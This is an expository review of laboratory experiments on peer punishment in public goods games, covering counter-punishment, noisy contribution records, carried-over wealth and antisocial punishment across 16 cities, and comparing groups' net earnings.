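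The contributions in this table come from Sparks and colleagues. The earnings are estimated directly from the contributions for the three conditions without punishment, and for the punishment groups from the average amount all participants took home, 8.25 Canadian dollars.

| | Contributed in rounds 1–7 | Contributed in rounds 34–40 | Contributed over all 40 rounds | Estimated earnings per person per round, in tokens |
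|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly punishment | 51% | 72% | 62% | 23.4 |
| Public disapproval | 44% | 31% | 38% | 24.5 |
| Private disapproval | 64% | 59% | 58% | 26.9 |
| No response possible | 35% | 33% | 35% | 24.2 |

Over the whole session, groups that could punish probably earned slightly less than groups with no way to respond, even though they contributed far more. Following the familiar pattern, they earned about 3.6 tokens per person per round less in the first seven rounds and about 1.5 more in the last seven. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the early one comes close (p = 0.06). If the late advantage were real and held steady, the groups would have needed about twenty more rounds to make up their losses.

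By the accounting rule, punishment in this experiment destroyed about 5.5 tokens per person per round in the first seven rounds and still about 3.2 in the last seven. Many groups punished little or not at all in the later rounds, so the others must have punished a good deal. The total number of points showed no clear downward trend.

Groups without punishment contributed about a third of their tokens late in the game in both places, so they don't explain why the Canadian result is worse than the Nottingham one. Groups with punishment reached only 72 percent of full contributions in Canada, compared with 88 percent in the second half of the Nottingham game. The students in Canada may have behaved less like long-term partners because they did not know how long the game would be. They also played in larger groups and kept the same player numbers throughout, so someone who had lost tokens could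 guess who was responsible. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

The disapproval conditions help show whether players respond to losing money or just to learning that others are displeased with them. Public disapproval raised contributions over the first seven rounds, but contributions later fell to about the level of groups that could not respond at all. Sparks and colleagues conclude that people learn to ignore disapproval that never has consequences. This fits the account of the threat above, because a threat that players can ignore without penalty should stop working once they have tested it.

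The private ratings result suggests that small samples can mislead. Nobody saw these ratings, so they could not have influenced anyone else's behaviour, but the groups that had them contributed a lot from the first round and earned the most. Sparks and colleagues found that only the first seven of the 14 groups had unusually high contributions, and they suspect a fluke. If so, chance alone moved average earnings by more than 2 tokens per person per round. For comparison, the Nottingham gain was about 3 tokens, with 17 groups per condition.

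### Better than what?

These experiments mostly compare punishment with doing nothing, but *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) compares it with a request to contribute. Students in Auckland played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four, then 20 more in which they either could punish each other or heard an experimenter read out a message every fourth round urging everyone to contribute all their tokens.

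In groups that stayed together, average earnings were 80 New Zealand cents per round with punishment and 82 with the message. Full cooperation would have earned each player a dollar and universal free riding 50 cents, so the normalised efficiencies are 0.60 and 0.64. The message worked at once, but its effect faded, and earnings fell from 97 cents in the first round with the message to 62 in the last. Earnings with punishment began at 64 cents and overtook those with the message later in the game. In a third version, the experimenter announced 12 more rounds, then added eight that the players did not expect, and read out the same message throughout. Those groups averaged 90 cents, and the groups with punishment had still not overtaken them after 30 rounds.

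Punishment was rather weak in this experiment, since each token spent on it removed only a tenth of the target's earnings, or 2 tokens from a player who had earned 20. Stronger punishment might have outperformed the message. Still, a group that has a cheap way to raise contributions gains less from punishment than the comparison with an unregulated group suggests.

### What the long-run claim covers

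The claim that punishment pays in the long run applies to groups whose members stay together, see exactly what the others each contributed, and never learn who punished them. Groups whose members changed did worse in Auckland, averaging 68 cents per round with punishment over the same number of rounds. Accurate information matters because punishment can stop only if players who contribute everything can count on the others seeing it.

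Engelmann and Nikiforakis explain that the Nottingham players received new identification numbers every round, so nobody could recognise a partner from an earlier round and take revenge. Outside the laboratory, people who punish a colleague or a neighbour can rarely count on staying anonymous.

Players also started each round with 20 new tokens, no matter how much they had lost in the previous round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) suspect that heavy early punishment could wipe out the long-run gain if it left people with less to contribute later, as it might if hunters were too weak after a fight to bring home much the next day.

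## What can cancel the long-run gain?

The gain in the 50-round Nottingham experiment came from groups with anonymous punishers, accurate information and new tokens every round. When other experimenters relaxed these conditions, players usually still contributed more if they could punish, but their groups seldom earned clearly more.

### When targets can hit back

Counter-punishment, or punishing people because they punished you, destroys tokens like any other punishment. It also makes punishing riskier, so contributors may leave free riders alone. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) found that contributors did become less willing to punish, and that their groups earned less than groups without any punishment.

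*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004), a working-paper version of the study, reports an experiment in which 60 students at Royal Holloway in London played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After the usual punishment stage, players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could punish them in return. Players' identifying numbers changed every round, so they could retaliate only in the round in which they were punished.

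In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 when members could punish and retaliate. In three control groups whose members could punish but not retaliate, they averaged 14.8. When retaliation was possible, contributions fell over the rounds, and more than half of the players gave nothing in the last round. Groups that stayed together earned less with punishment and retaliation than without punishment in six of the ten rounds. Groups whose members changed every round earned less in nine of the ten.

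Players in the fixed groups retaliated against only 30 percent of punishments, so revenge can explain only part of the damage. Punishment had also largely stopped raising contributions. Only 30 percent of the players who received points contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. One player spent 77 points punishing the rest of the group, but they still did not give more. By the last two rounds, the difference in earnings had shrunk almost to zero because most players had stopped contributing and punishing. A longer game might therefore have brought neither a gain nor much further loss.

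Players with a second chance to punish could use it for revenge, but they could also use it against people who let free riders off or who punish contributors. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separated these uses by varying what players found out. The 120 students in Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each condition.

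| Punishment stages per round | What players learned about earlier punishment | Average contribution | Points given per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing about who gave them points | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Two | Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Two | Who punished whom | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Two | Only who punished them | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Five | Who punished whom | 9.9 | 4.1 |

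The second stage did no harm when players could not tell who had punished them. Contributions were lowest when players knew only who had punished them and could use that information mainly for revenge. In that condition, people who punished more than average punished about half a point less in the next round for every counter-punishment point they received.

Those groups earned an average of 19.94 tokens per person per round, slightly less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. By the accounting rule, their contributions created 4.3 tokens per person, and punishment destroyed 4.4. With five punishment stages, average earnings stayed below 20 tokens in every round and were negative in the early ones. Denant-Boemont and colleagues ran no groups without punishment, but such groups usually earn a little more than 20, so the true loss was probably larger.

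A feud they describe shows how the costs add up. In one round, players A, B, C and D contributed 12, 8, 12 and 0 tokens. A gave D five points, and D gave one back. A then gave D three more, D gave A two, and A gave D another two. The ten points D received wiped out D's earnings of 32.8 tokens. D's three points reduced A's earnings by 6.2 tokens, and the two players paid a total of 18 tokens to give the points. The feud destroyed 57 tokens, about three times the 19.2 that the group's contributions had created.

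### Do feuds die out in a longer game?

Engelmann and Nikiforakis included a third condition in their 30-round Melbourne experiment to test whether a long horizon helps when players can take revenge. In this condition, a round continued as long as somebody kept punishing and players had tokens left to spend or lose. Everyone saw who had punished whom, and each player kept the same ID number throughout, so players could also take revenge in a later round. Ten groups played in each condition.

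| Average per person per round | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Repeated stages, punishers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 5.17 | 13.54 | 12.63 |
| Points given, rounds 1–15 | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Points given, rounds 16–30 | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

Over all 30 rounds, repeated punishment raised earnings by about 0.8 tokens per person per round, compared with 2.5 for a single anonymous stage. (Engelmann and Nikiforakis print average earnings of 23.00 for the condition with repeated stages, but their figures for the two halves give 23.90, and so does the accounting rule.)

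Contributions held up well, unlike in London and Rennes, but punishment did not fade. In the second half, groups with repeated stages earned 3.4 tokens less than groups with one anonymous stage. Continued punishment explains about 2 of those tokens, and lower contributions explain the rest.

Most of the extra punishment came from two groups whose members feuded for a long time. The other eight may have done nearly as well as groups with anonymous punishment. If so, revenge does serious harm to a few groups rather than a little to every group, and a group can't know in advance whether it will be one of them.

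The experiment is too small to show that the long-run gain disappears. The 1.7 tokens that groups with repeated punishment gained in the second half could easily be chance (p = 0.88), but the difference between the two kinds of punishment could also be chance (p = 0.33). The trend is better evidence of a lasting problem. With a single anonymous stage, earnings climbed steadily. With repeated stages, the groups' advantage over those without punishment went up and down: it was 2.1 tokens in rounds 16 to 20, slightly below zero in rounds 21 to 25, and 3.2 in the last five rounds.

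### Why people take revenge

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tried to learn what players were thinking. At the University of York, 336 students played 15 rounds of the usual four-player game. Some played as individuals and others in teams of three, with each team acting as one player. Team members chatted for a minute before each decision, and two coders later classified their messages.

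The option to punish and counter-punish did not significantly raise contributions or earnings, for individuals or for teams. Most first-stage punishment went to players who had contributed less than the group average, which should have helped cooperation. But punishers lost an average of 1.9 tokens to each act of revenge when they had punished a low contributor and 2.6 when they had punished another player, a difference that is not statistically significant. Players therefore took revenge without much regard for whether they had deserved the original punishment.

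According to the chats, teams retaliated when they were angry, and anger also contributed to the original punishments. This makes it less likely that players were deliberately building a reputation for retaliation and would stop once they had one. However, the chats show only what people were willing to write to two teammates, and teams may talk themselves into an angry response more easily than a person deciding alone.

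Whether punishment provokes revenge also seems to depend on who punishes. Muñoz and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared punishment by the victim of a bad act with identical punishment by an unaffected outsider. Punishment by the victim was 66 percent more likely to provoke revenge. They expected this because people more readily suspect victims of punishing for selfish reasons. In a public goods game, every member loses when someone free rides, so everyone who punishes is a victim.

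### When the group gets a contribution wrong

In the games so far, players knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner made this information unreliable. Their players in Sydney played the three-player, 50-round Nottingham game, but had to contribute either all 20 tokens or none. In the conditions with noise, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing to the group as "no contribution". Free riders never appeared as contributors. Players knew these odds. They learned their real earnings only at the end, so they could not use them to work out what the others had done.

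Ordinary punishment had the usual prices, with each point taking 3 tokens from the target. With strong punishment, each point took 6 tokens and could push the target's earnings for the round below zero. Each of the six conditions had 18 to 20 groups.

| Records | Punishment | Contribution | Points given | Net earnings | Change due to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | none | 22.80 | |
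| Accurate | Ordinary | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 | +0.86 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 | +2.65 |
| Noisy | None | 4.04 | none | 22.02 | |
| Noisy | Ordinary | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 | −2.92 |
| Noisy | Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 | +1.46 |

With noisy records, ordinary punishment left groups worse off than if all three players had kept their tokens and never punished. It raised contributions by 5.6 tokens, which created 2.8 tokens per person, but the 1.45 punishment points destroyed about 5.7 tokens. The loss relative to groups without punishment is significant in a regression that allows for trends over time, but not in a simple comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). More rounds probably would not have helped, because earnings had levelled off by the second half of the game.

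False records keep punishment going even when everyone contributes. In the noisy game with ordinary punishment, players gave an average of 2.24 points in response to a "no contribution" record, and each point destroyed 4 tokens. If three players who always contribute reacted the same way, each false record would cost the group about 9 tokens. Each player gets a false record in one round out of ten on average, so the cost would be 0.9 tokens per person per round, as high in round 50 as in round 1. With accurate records, the cost would be zero. Groups in the accurate conditions that both started and finished with full contributions never punished.

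But 0.9 tokens is too little to explain the loss by itself, since full cooperation is worth 10 tokens per person per round in this game. In the noisy groups with ordinary punishment, players contributed only 48 percent of the time, so false records made up only about 5 percent of all records. By the same calculation, punishing people for those records destroyed about 0.4 tokens per person per round. Most of the loss came from punishing real free riders, who kept free riding.

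Errors seem to have done more harm by preventing cooperation from developing. Players who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Even those who knew that the group had seen a false record reacted this way, though less strongly. When records contained errors, players whose record correctly showed a contribution also received about twice as many punishment points as such players did when all records were accurate, perhaps because others were still punishing them for something in an earlier round.

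A record of "no contribution" also becomes less reliable as more of the group contributes. If half the players contribute, about 9 percent of these records are false. If nine in ten contribute, 47 percent are false, and if everyone does, all of them are. A group that cooperates well should therefore overlook an occasional bad record, but this lets players occasionally free ride without consequences.

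Strong punishment worked better because it made free riding cost much more. Players with a "no contribution" record lost about 10 tokens on average, as much as they saved by keeping their endowment, compared with less than 7 under ordinary punishment. But mistakes also cost more, and false records would cost about 1.2 tokens per person per round in a group that always cooperated. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that the benefits and costs of strong punishment roughly cancelled out, since its gain of 1.46 tokens was not statistically significant.

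The accurate conditions also weaken the case for ordinary punishment. They closely followed the Nottingham design, but the gain was only 0.86 tokens, compared with about 3 in Nottingham, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). The all-or-nothing choice may have made it harder for groups to build cooperation gradually.

### When losses carry over

In *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) tested their suspicion that early losses could wipe out the long-run gain. They had 72 people in Erfurt play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Everyone started with 20 tokens and carried whatever they had at the end of each round, plus 2 tokens, into the next. Nine groups could punish and nine could not. A small punishment cost about a third of what it took from the target, as in the usual game, but larger ones cost more per token taken.

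Early losses can become very large in such a game. If everyone contributes everything, the group's wealth grows by 60 percent a round, so a token destroyed in round 1 would have become about 7,600 tokens by round 20. If players contribute a quarter of their wealth, that token would have become 14.

However, the gains from cooperation also compound. Suppose a group would contribute 40 percent of its wealth each round without punishment, and a burst of punishment in round 1 destroys a fifth of its wealth. Leaving aside the 2 extra tokens, the group recovers by round 20 if it contributes just over 42 percent from then on. Continual punishment is much harder to make up for. To end up as rich as it would have been without punishment, the group has to contribute 51 percent if it destroys 5 percent of its wealth every round, and 92 percent if it destroys 20 percent. Compounding therefore doesn't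 rule out a long-run gain, provided the punishment is brief.

The Erfurt results fit this reasoning. Final wealth was about the same with and without punishment (p = 0.73), but it varied widely among the groups that could punish. One of them ended up the richest of all. Another contributed an unusually large share of its wealth in most rounds, yet stayed about as poor as the second-poorest group without punishment.

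Early revenge seems to account for much of the difference in final wealth among groups with punishment. Groups in which someone retaliated in round 2 or 3 tended to finish poorer, though with only nine groups this link is suggestive at best (p = 0.06). Retaliation was more common where all the high contributors had punished in round 1. How much players contributed in round 1 did not predict how rich a group with punishment became, although it did in groups without punishment.

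Rarely punishing did not guarantee success either. One group hardly punished until the last two rounds, and it did only about as well as the typical group that could not punish. Rockenbach and Wolff think that the successful groups shared an understanding of when and how heavily to punish, but they infer this from the groups' behavior and did not ask players what they considered acceptable.

It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to compounding. Players kept the same identifying letter throughout, so unlike the Nottingham players, they could take revenge in later rounds. An experiment with carried-over wealth and new letters every round would separate the effect of compounding from that of revenge. The payment formula may also have mattered. To keep the largest payments affordable, the experimenters made pay rise much more slowly than token totals, so a player who lost half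 of their final tokens lost only 18 percent of their pay. People might punish more carefully if their livelihood were at stake.

### How common are these conditions?

*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) studied how strangers reacted to norm violations in everyday life. Worse violations did not attract more punishment, and people worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. Members of a lasting group might act differently because, unlike strangers, they have a future together to protect. Still, fear of revenge clearly exists outside the laboratory too.

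People outside the laboratory can talk, but most players in these experiments could not. Andrighetto et al. found that contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish. They also compared their results with earlier experiments and found no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation, which is a reason to doubt that revenge always ruins a group. But if talking raised the earnings, the result doesn't show that punishment added anything.

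Rockenbach and Wolff also cite a 2011 experiment by Nicklisch and Wolff in which players could retaliate. Earnings settled about a third of the way from universal free riding to full cooperation, more than groups without punishment usually earn towards the end of a game. The Melbourne groups with repeated punishment did about as well, with a normalised efficiency of 0.36 in the second half, compared with 0.22 for groups without punishment. So revenge need not leave a group poorer in the long run than it would be without punishment, even if it takes away most of what punishment could have gained.

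How often errors matter depends on the kind of contribution. Flatmates can check who has paid the rent, but a project team may not notice a member's evening of useful work if it produced nothing visible. Real colleagues can explain themselves, whereas the Sydney players could not dispute a wrong record. But colleagues can also lie, so a free rider could pass for a contributor, which was impossible in Sydney.

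Compounding matters most where people live on what they produced together, as in a fishing crew that saves up for a better boat, and much less among employees whose salaries don't depend on how the previous month went.

These problems may also make each other worse. Someone who contributed and was punished anyway has more reason than most to retaliate. Players in the Sydney experiment could not identify who had punished them, so the losses measured there don't include feuds that start with a mistaken punishment.

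The 50-round result is best understood as a special case, and the Sydney results suggest that even groups that meet its conditions may gain less than the Nottingham groups did. Nor do these experiments show that peer punishment generally makes lasting groups poorer. Net earnings were clearly poor with five stages of open punishment in Rennes and with ordinary punishment under noise in Sydney. In Melbourne and Erfurt, and with strong punishment under noise, groups that could punish earned about as much, net, as groups that could not.

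## How much does punishing cooperators cost a group?

Some players punish contributors even when everyone sees accurate contributions and nobody can find out who punished them. Economists call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher, and prosocial if the target contributed less. At the usual prices, either kind of punishment point destroys 4 tokens, but an antisocial point often punishes someone who was already cooperating.

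### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 university students play the standard four-player game in 16 participant pools, from Boston to Muscat. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, usually in that order. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class, so differences between pools are less likely to be due to age or income.

Free riders received fairly similar punishment everywhere, but punishment of contributors varied. Players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham hardly ever punished someone who had given more than they had, while players in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh punished such contributors heavily. In some participant pools, contributors were punished as heavily as free riders.

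Average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston with it. The increase was at least weakly significant in 11 of the 16 pools, and contributions did not change significantly in the other five. Pools with more antisocial punishment contributed less when players could punish (rank correlation of −0.90).

The pools that went on to punish contributors most also gave least in the first round with punishment, so part of this relationship existed before anyone had punished. Students in Muscat gave 10 tokens when nobody could punish, slightly more than students in Boston, so the low contributions weren't simply due to a general unwillingness to cooperate. Perhaps students in these pools expected their fellow students to punish contributors.

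Low cooperation also seems unlikely to cause antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how common cooperation was in a prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high. If the same holds in larger groups, the negative correlation across cities probably arises because antisocial punishment discourages contributions.

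### What the groups earned

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (Suleiman and Samid, 2021) reanalyses the raw data and gives the average earnings of four kinds of player in each city. Combining these averages gives each pool's net earnings with punishment. Earnings without punishment can be calculated from the contributions. All figures in the table are in tokens per person per round.

| | Contribution without → with punishment | Earnings without | Earnings with | Change | Destroyed by punishment |
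|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 → 18.0 | 25.58 | 27.93 | +2.35 | 2.87 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 → 17.7 | 26.90 | 27.67 | +0.77 | 2.95 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 → 14.1 | 22.94 | 23.09 | +0.15 | 5.37 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 → 15.0 | 24.14 | 24.08 | −0.06 | 4.92 |
| Bonn | 9.2 → 14.5 | 25.52 | 24.12 | −1.40 | 4.58 |
| Samara | 9.7 → 11.7 | 25.82 | 17.84 | −7.98 | 9.18 |
| Athens | 6.4 → 5.7 | 23.84 | 13.20 | −10.64 | 10.22 |
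| Muscat | 10.0 → 9.9 | 26.00 | 10.96 | −15.04 | 14.98 |

Only three of the 16 pools, Boston, Copenhagen and Melbourne, earned more with punishment, and Melbourne's gain was negligible. In six pools, players ended the average round with fewer than the 20 tokens they started with.

The eight pools with the least antisocial punishment lost an average of about 0.15 tokens per person per round, while the other eight lost an average of 7.5. Most groups played without punishment first, so experience may account for some of the change within each city, but it can hardly account for such a large gap between cities that followed much the same procedure.

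### Where the losses come from

When players could punish, groups in Boston earned 17 tokens more per person per round than groups in Muscat. Muscat's lower contributions account for about 5 of those tokens, and the other 12 come from its heavier punishment, which destroyed more tokens.

Some of that heavier punishment hit low contributors. In Suleiman and Samid's own experiment in Haifa, many players punished both low and high contributors. In groups that stayed together, these players spent 1.34 tokens a round on punishing people who had given less than they had and 1.58 on punishing people who had given at least as much. If players in Muscat behaved similarly, prosocial punishment destroyed a large share of the tokens there too.

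A second loss arises when contributors who receive punishment points give less afterwards. *When is punishment harmful to cooperation?* (Fu and Putterman, 2018) measured this in the data from the 16 cities. Each antisocial point a player received was associated with a drop in that player's next contribution of 0.44 tokens in Muscat and 0.93 tokens in Dnipropetrovsk, but there was no detectable drop in Boston (Fu and Putterman, 2018, appendix).

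Even the drop in Dnipropetrovsk costs the group only 0.56 tokens a round, so it would have to last about seven rounds to match the 4 tokens that the punishment point destroyed immediately. These estimates may be too high, because people who have just given more than the rest of their group tend to give less next time anyway. When Fu and Putterman allowed for this, the drop in giving shrank to about 0.17 tokens per point in the eight most antisocial pools. In the other eight, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

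Antisocial punishment also weakens deterrence, because even punished free riders have less reason to change when contributing doesn't protect them from losing tokens. In Boston, players gave 1.64 tokens more in the next round for each prosocial point they received, compared with 0.37 in Muscat. If these increases last, a prosocial point recovers the 4 tokens it destroys in about four rounds in Boston, but takes 18 in Muscat. Punishing free riders in Muscat was therefore a poor investment over ten rounds, even for a player who never punished a contributor.

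Herrmann and colleagues found the same pattern across the 16 pools, with low contributors responding less to each punishment point where antisocial punishment was more common. They suggest that people who expect to be punished whatever they give see little reason to give more. They also suggest that students in some places may have felt less ashamed of being punished for a low contribution. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

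### When does contributing protect a player?

The payoffs determine how much protection a contributor needs. With an MPCR of a, contributing one more token costs a player 1 − a tokens, or 0.6 in the usual game. Each punishment point takes d tokens (here 3) from its target.

Let s be the targeting slope, the change in the number of points a player receives for each extra token contributed. It is negative if low contributors receive more points. One extra token then changes the player's earnings by

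−(1 − a) − d × s.

This is positive only if s is below −(1 − a)/d, which is −0.6/3 = −0.2. A selfish player therefore gains by contributing more only if each extra token reduces the punishment received by more than 0.2 points. To earn as much as a free rider who contributes nothing, a player who contributes all 20 tokens must receive at least four fewer punishment points.

| Targeting slope | Effect of one extra contributed token on the giver's earnings |
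|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.3 |
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.6 |
| +0.1 | −0.9 |

With a slope of zero, punishment only costs the group tokens. If every member receives five punishment points each round, whatever they contribute, the group loses 20 tokens per person and free riding stays exactly as profitable as it would be without punishment. With a positive slope, free riding is more profitable than it would be without punishment. The condition does not depend on why players punish, so it applies equally to language models.

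Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, estimated the slope in the data from the 16 cities. Each extra token a player contributed generally reduced the punishment received from a single punisher by 0.05 to 0.10 points. Every player faces three punishers, so the total slope is about −0.15 to −0.30, a range that includes the threshold. In Muscat and Riyadh, the slope could not be distinguished from zero.

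The slope varies a good deal around its average. Andrews's online appendix gives estimates for each level of the target's contribution and shows how they depend on the punisher's contribution. Applying them to a player whose three partners all contribute the same amount gives the following slopes.

| Each of the other three contributes | Player moves from 0 to 5 | From 5 to 10 | From 10 to 15 | From 15 to 20 |
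|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.75 | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 0 | −0.39 | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.19 |

Among full contributors, a person earns more with each step up to a contribution of 20 tokens, though the last step adds very little. Among people who give 10, giving more raises a person's earnings only up to about 10 tokens. Among free riders, giving a few tokens raises earnings, but giving more than 10 attracts extra punishment.

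This may help explain why contributions in the 16 cities settled at such different levels. Punishment rewarded players for roughly matching their group's contributions, which helps groups that start high but not those that start low. However, the estimates pool all the cities, and the individual entries are imprecise. Partners who contributed nothing were also more common in some cities, so the bottom row may partly reflect those cities.

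Meeting the condition on average does not guarantee cooperation either. Andrews's estimates by city imply that the slope at each pool's average contribution is about −0.4 in Boston and nearly zero in Muscat and Riyadh, as expected. But the slope in Athens is about −0.3, even though Athens had the lowest contributions. That pool had only 44 students, so the estimate may be off. The students may also never have discovered that contributing would pay, since players saw only the total number of points they received and would have had to find out by trying.

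### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the students' societies. They measured norms of civic cooperation using World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They measured the rule of law with an index that combines views on contract enforcement, the police, the courts and crime.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and in countries with a weaker rule of law. Each measure still predicted antisocial punishment when the regression included both. Participants in countries with stronger civic norms also punished free riders more harshly, but the rule of law had no clear relation to how harshly free riders were punished.

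The link between civic norms and antisocial punishment is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than you would expect from the number of observations. The regressions use nearly 20,000 punishment decisions from only 15 countries. The standard errors treat each group of four as independent, even though groups from the same city share much more than their country's score for civic norms. Several other measures of the societies, including how individualist they are, also predict antisocial punishment, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

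A meta-analysis of a wider set of experiments, by Balliet and Van Lange, offers some support. It covered 18 societies and, according to the review *Punishment*, the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthier societies and in those where people trust each other. It also found signs that experiments with favourable results were more likely to be published, and it measured cooperation, which can rise while earnings fall.

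### Who punishes contributors?

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely motive for antisocial punishment in most participant pools. Low contributors who were punished might strike back at high contributors, whom they suspected of punishing them. Across the whole data set, players who received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next.

Suleiman and Samid dispute this. They point out that among the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, the link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. In their own experiment in Haifa, 192 students played six rounds with punishment, some in fixed groups and some with new partners every round. Players spent about as much on punishing contributors in the changing groups as in the fixed ones, although revenge makes little sense against people one has never met. They also did not spend more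 after receiving punishment. The changing groups provide only five independent sessions, so this is better evidence against revenge as the main motive than against revenge playing any part.

They also found that few people punish only contributors. Of the 1,120 students in the original experiment, 198 never punished, 445 punished only people who had given less than they had, and 82 punished only people who had given as much or more. The remaining 395 did both. The share of players who did both was 11 percent in Boston, 55 percent in Athens and 63 percent in Muscat. Suleiman and Samid call these players norm-keepers, on the theory that they punish anyone who gives more or less than they do.

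Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, found a similar division using a different method, a statistical model that grouped players by how they punished. It put 35 percent in a type that punishes both free riders and contributors, and 65 percent in a type that punishes only free riders. About three quarters of players stayed in the same type from the first half of the game to the second.

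Groups made up entirely of players who punish both cooperators and free riders earned 15.00 tokens per person per round, while groups with no such player earned 25.49. Each additional player of this type was associated with a loss of 3.15 tokens per person, or nearly 13 for the whole group. Some of this loss may be due to the city rather than the player, since these players were most common in cities where the game went badly in every respect.

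In their reanalysis, Suleiman and Samid also found that most of the increase in contributions came from people who never punished and people who punished only free riders. Both groups already gave a fair amount. This differs from the usual account, in which punishment works because free riders start to contribute. Much of the increase came in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished.

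This evidence against deterrence is weaker than it looks, because Suleiman and Samid sorted players by how they punished, which depends on what they contributed. A former free rider who starts giving all 20 tokens can no longer punish anyone who gives more, and so will probably be classed as punishing only free riders. The sorting therefore moves players who were deterred into the cooperative categories. We would also expect a jump in the first round if people respond to the threat. The reanalysis is more convincing on motives, where it suggests that stopping revenge would not stop most antisocial punishment.

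### A game in which free riding is impossible

Antisocial punishment also depends on the game. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran two games with 116 students in Valencia, in a region where earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Each player received 50 tokens a round, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

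The first game was an ordinary public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5. In the second, a weakest-link game, each player kept whatever they did not contribute and received twice the lowest contribution in the group.

Suppose three players give 50 tokens and the fourth gives 10. The fourth player would have earned 100 tokens in either game by contributing everything, but instead earns 120 in the ordinary game and only 60 in the weakest-link game. Someone who gives little in the weakest-link game is making a mistake or does not trust the others, and gains nothing at their expense.

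| | Ordinary game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chances for prosocial punishment that players used | 47.6% | 34.2% |
| Share of chances for antisocial punishment that players used | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Normalised efficiency without punishment | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Normalised efficiency with punishment | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Groups that earned more with punishment | 4 of 15 | 11 of 14 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in prosocial punishment but is unlikely to explain the difference in antisocial punishment. The earnings gain in the weakest-link game is statistically significant, while the loss in the ordinary game is just short of significance (p = 0.06).

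In the ordinary game, the option to punish raised contributions from 41 to 60 percent of the maximum. That alone would have raised normalised efficiency by 0.18, but the punishment itself lowered it by 0.42. The groups therefore ended up much poorer, even though they had twice as many rounds to benefit as the groups in the 16 cities.

Students from the same university thus punished contributors often in one game and seldom in the other, which is evidence against treating antisocial punishment as a fixed trait of a culture. But the weakest-link game doesn't show how much an ordinary group would gain by eliminating antisocial punishment. In that game, a player whose low contribution holds the group back already has a good reason to contribute more, so even a little punishment may be enough for the group to settle on a high contribution.

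### Does antisocial mean inefficient?

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the option to punish benefits a society only if strong norms of cooperation accompany it. The earnings suggest that over ten rounds, such norms are not enough to make peer punishment pay, even when people aim it properly.

In Bonn, where contributors were seldom punished, the option to punish raised contributions by 5.3 tokens per person. The higher contributions added 3.2 tokens to earnings, but punishment destroyed 4.6. St. Gallen, Zurich and Chengdu also had little antisocial punishment and lost between 0.5 and 0.9 tokens per person per round. Copenhagen had the most antisocial punishment of the eight better-behaved pools, yet it gained more than any of the others except Boston.

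Earnings in groups without a single player who punishes both ways support the same conclusion. Bruhin and colleagues put them at 25.49 tokens, while the average player in the 16 cities earned about 25.3 without punishment. These groups seem only to have broken even, though they were not a random selection and might have earned somewhat more or less than average without punishment.

Much of this reflects the early costs of punishment. Across all the cities, earnings with punishment rose by about 0.7 tokens a round until the last round, when they fell by nearly 4. Pools that roughly broke even after ten rounds would probably have gained from a longer game, but Muscat would have needed a complete change in behaviour to do so.

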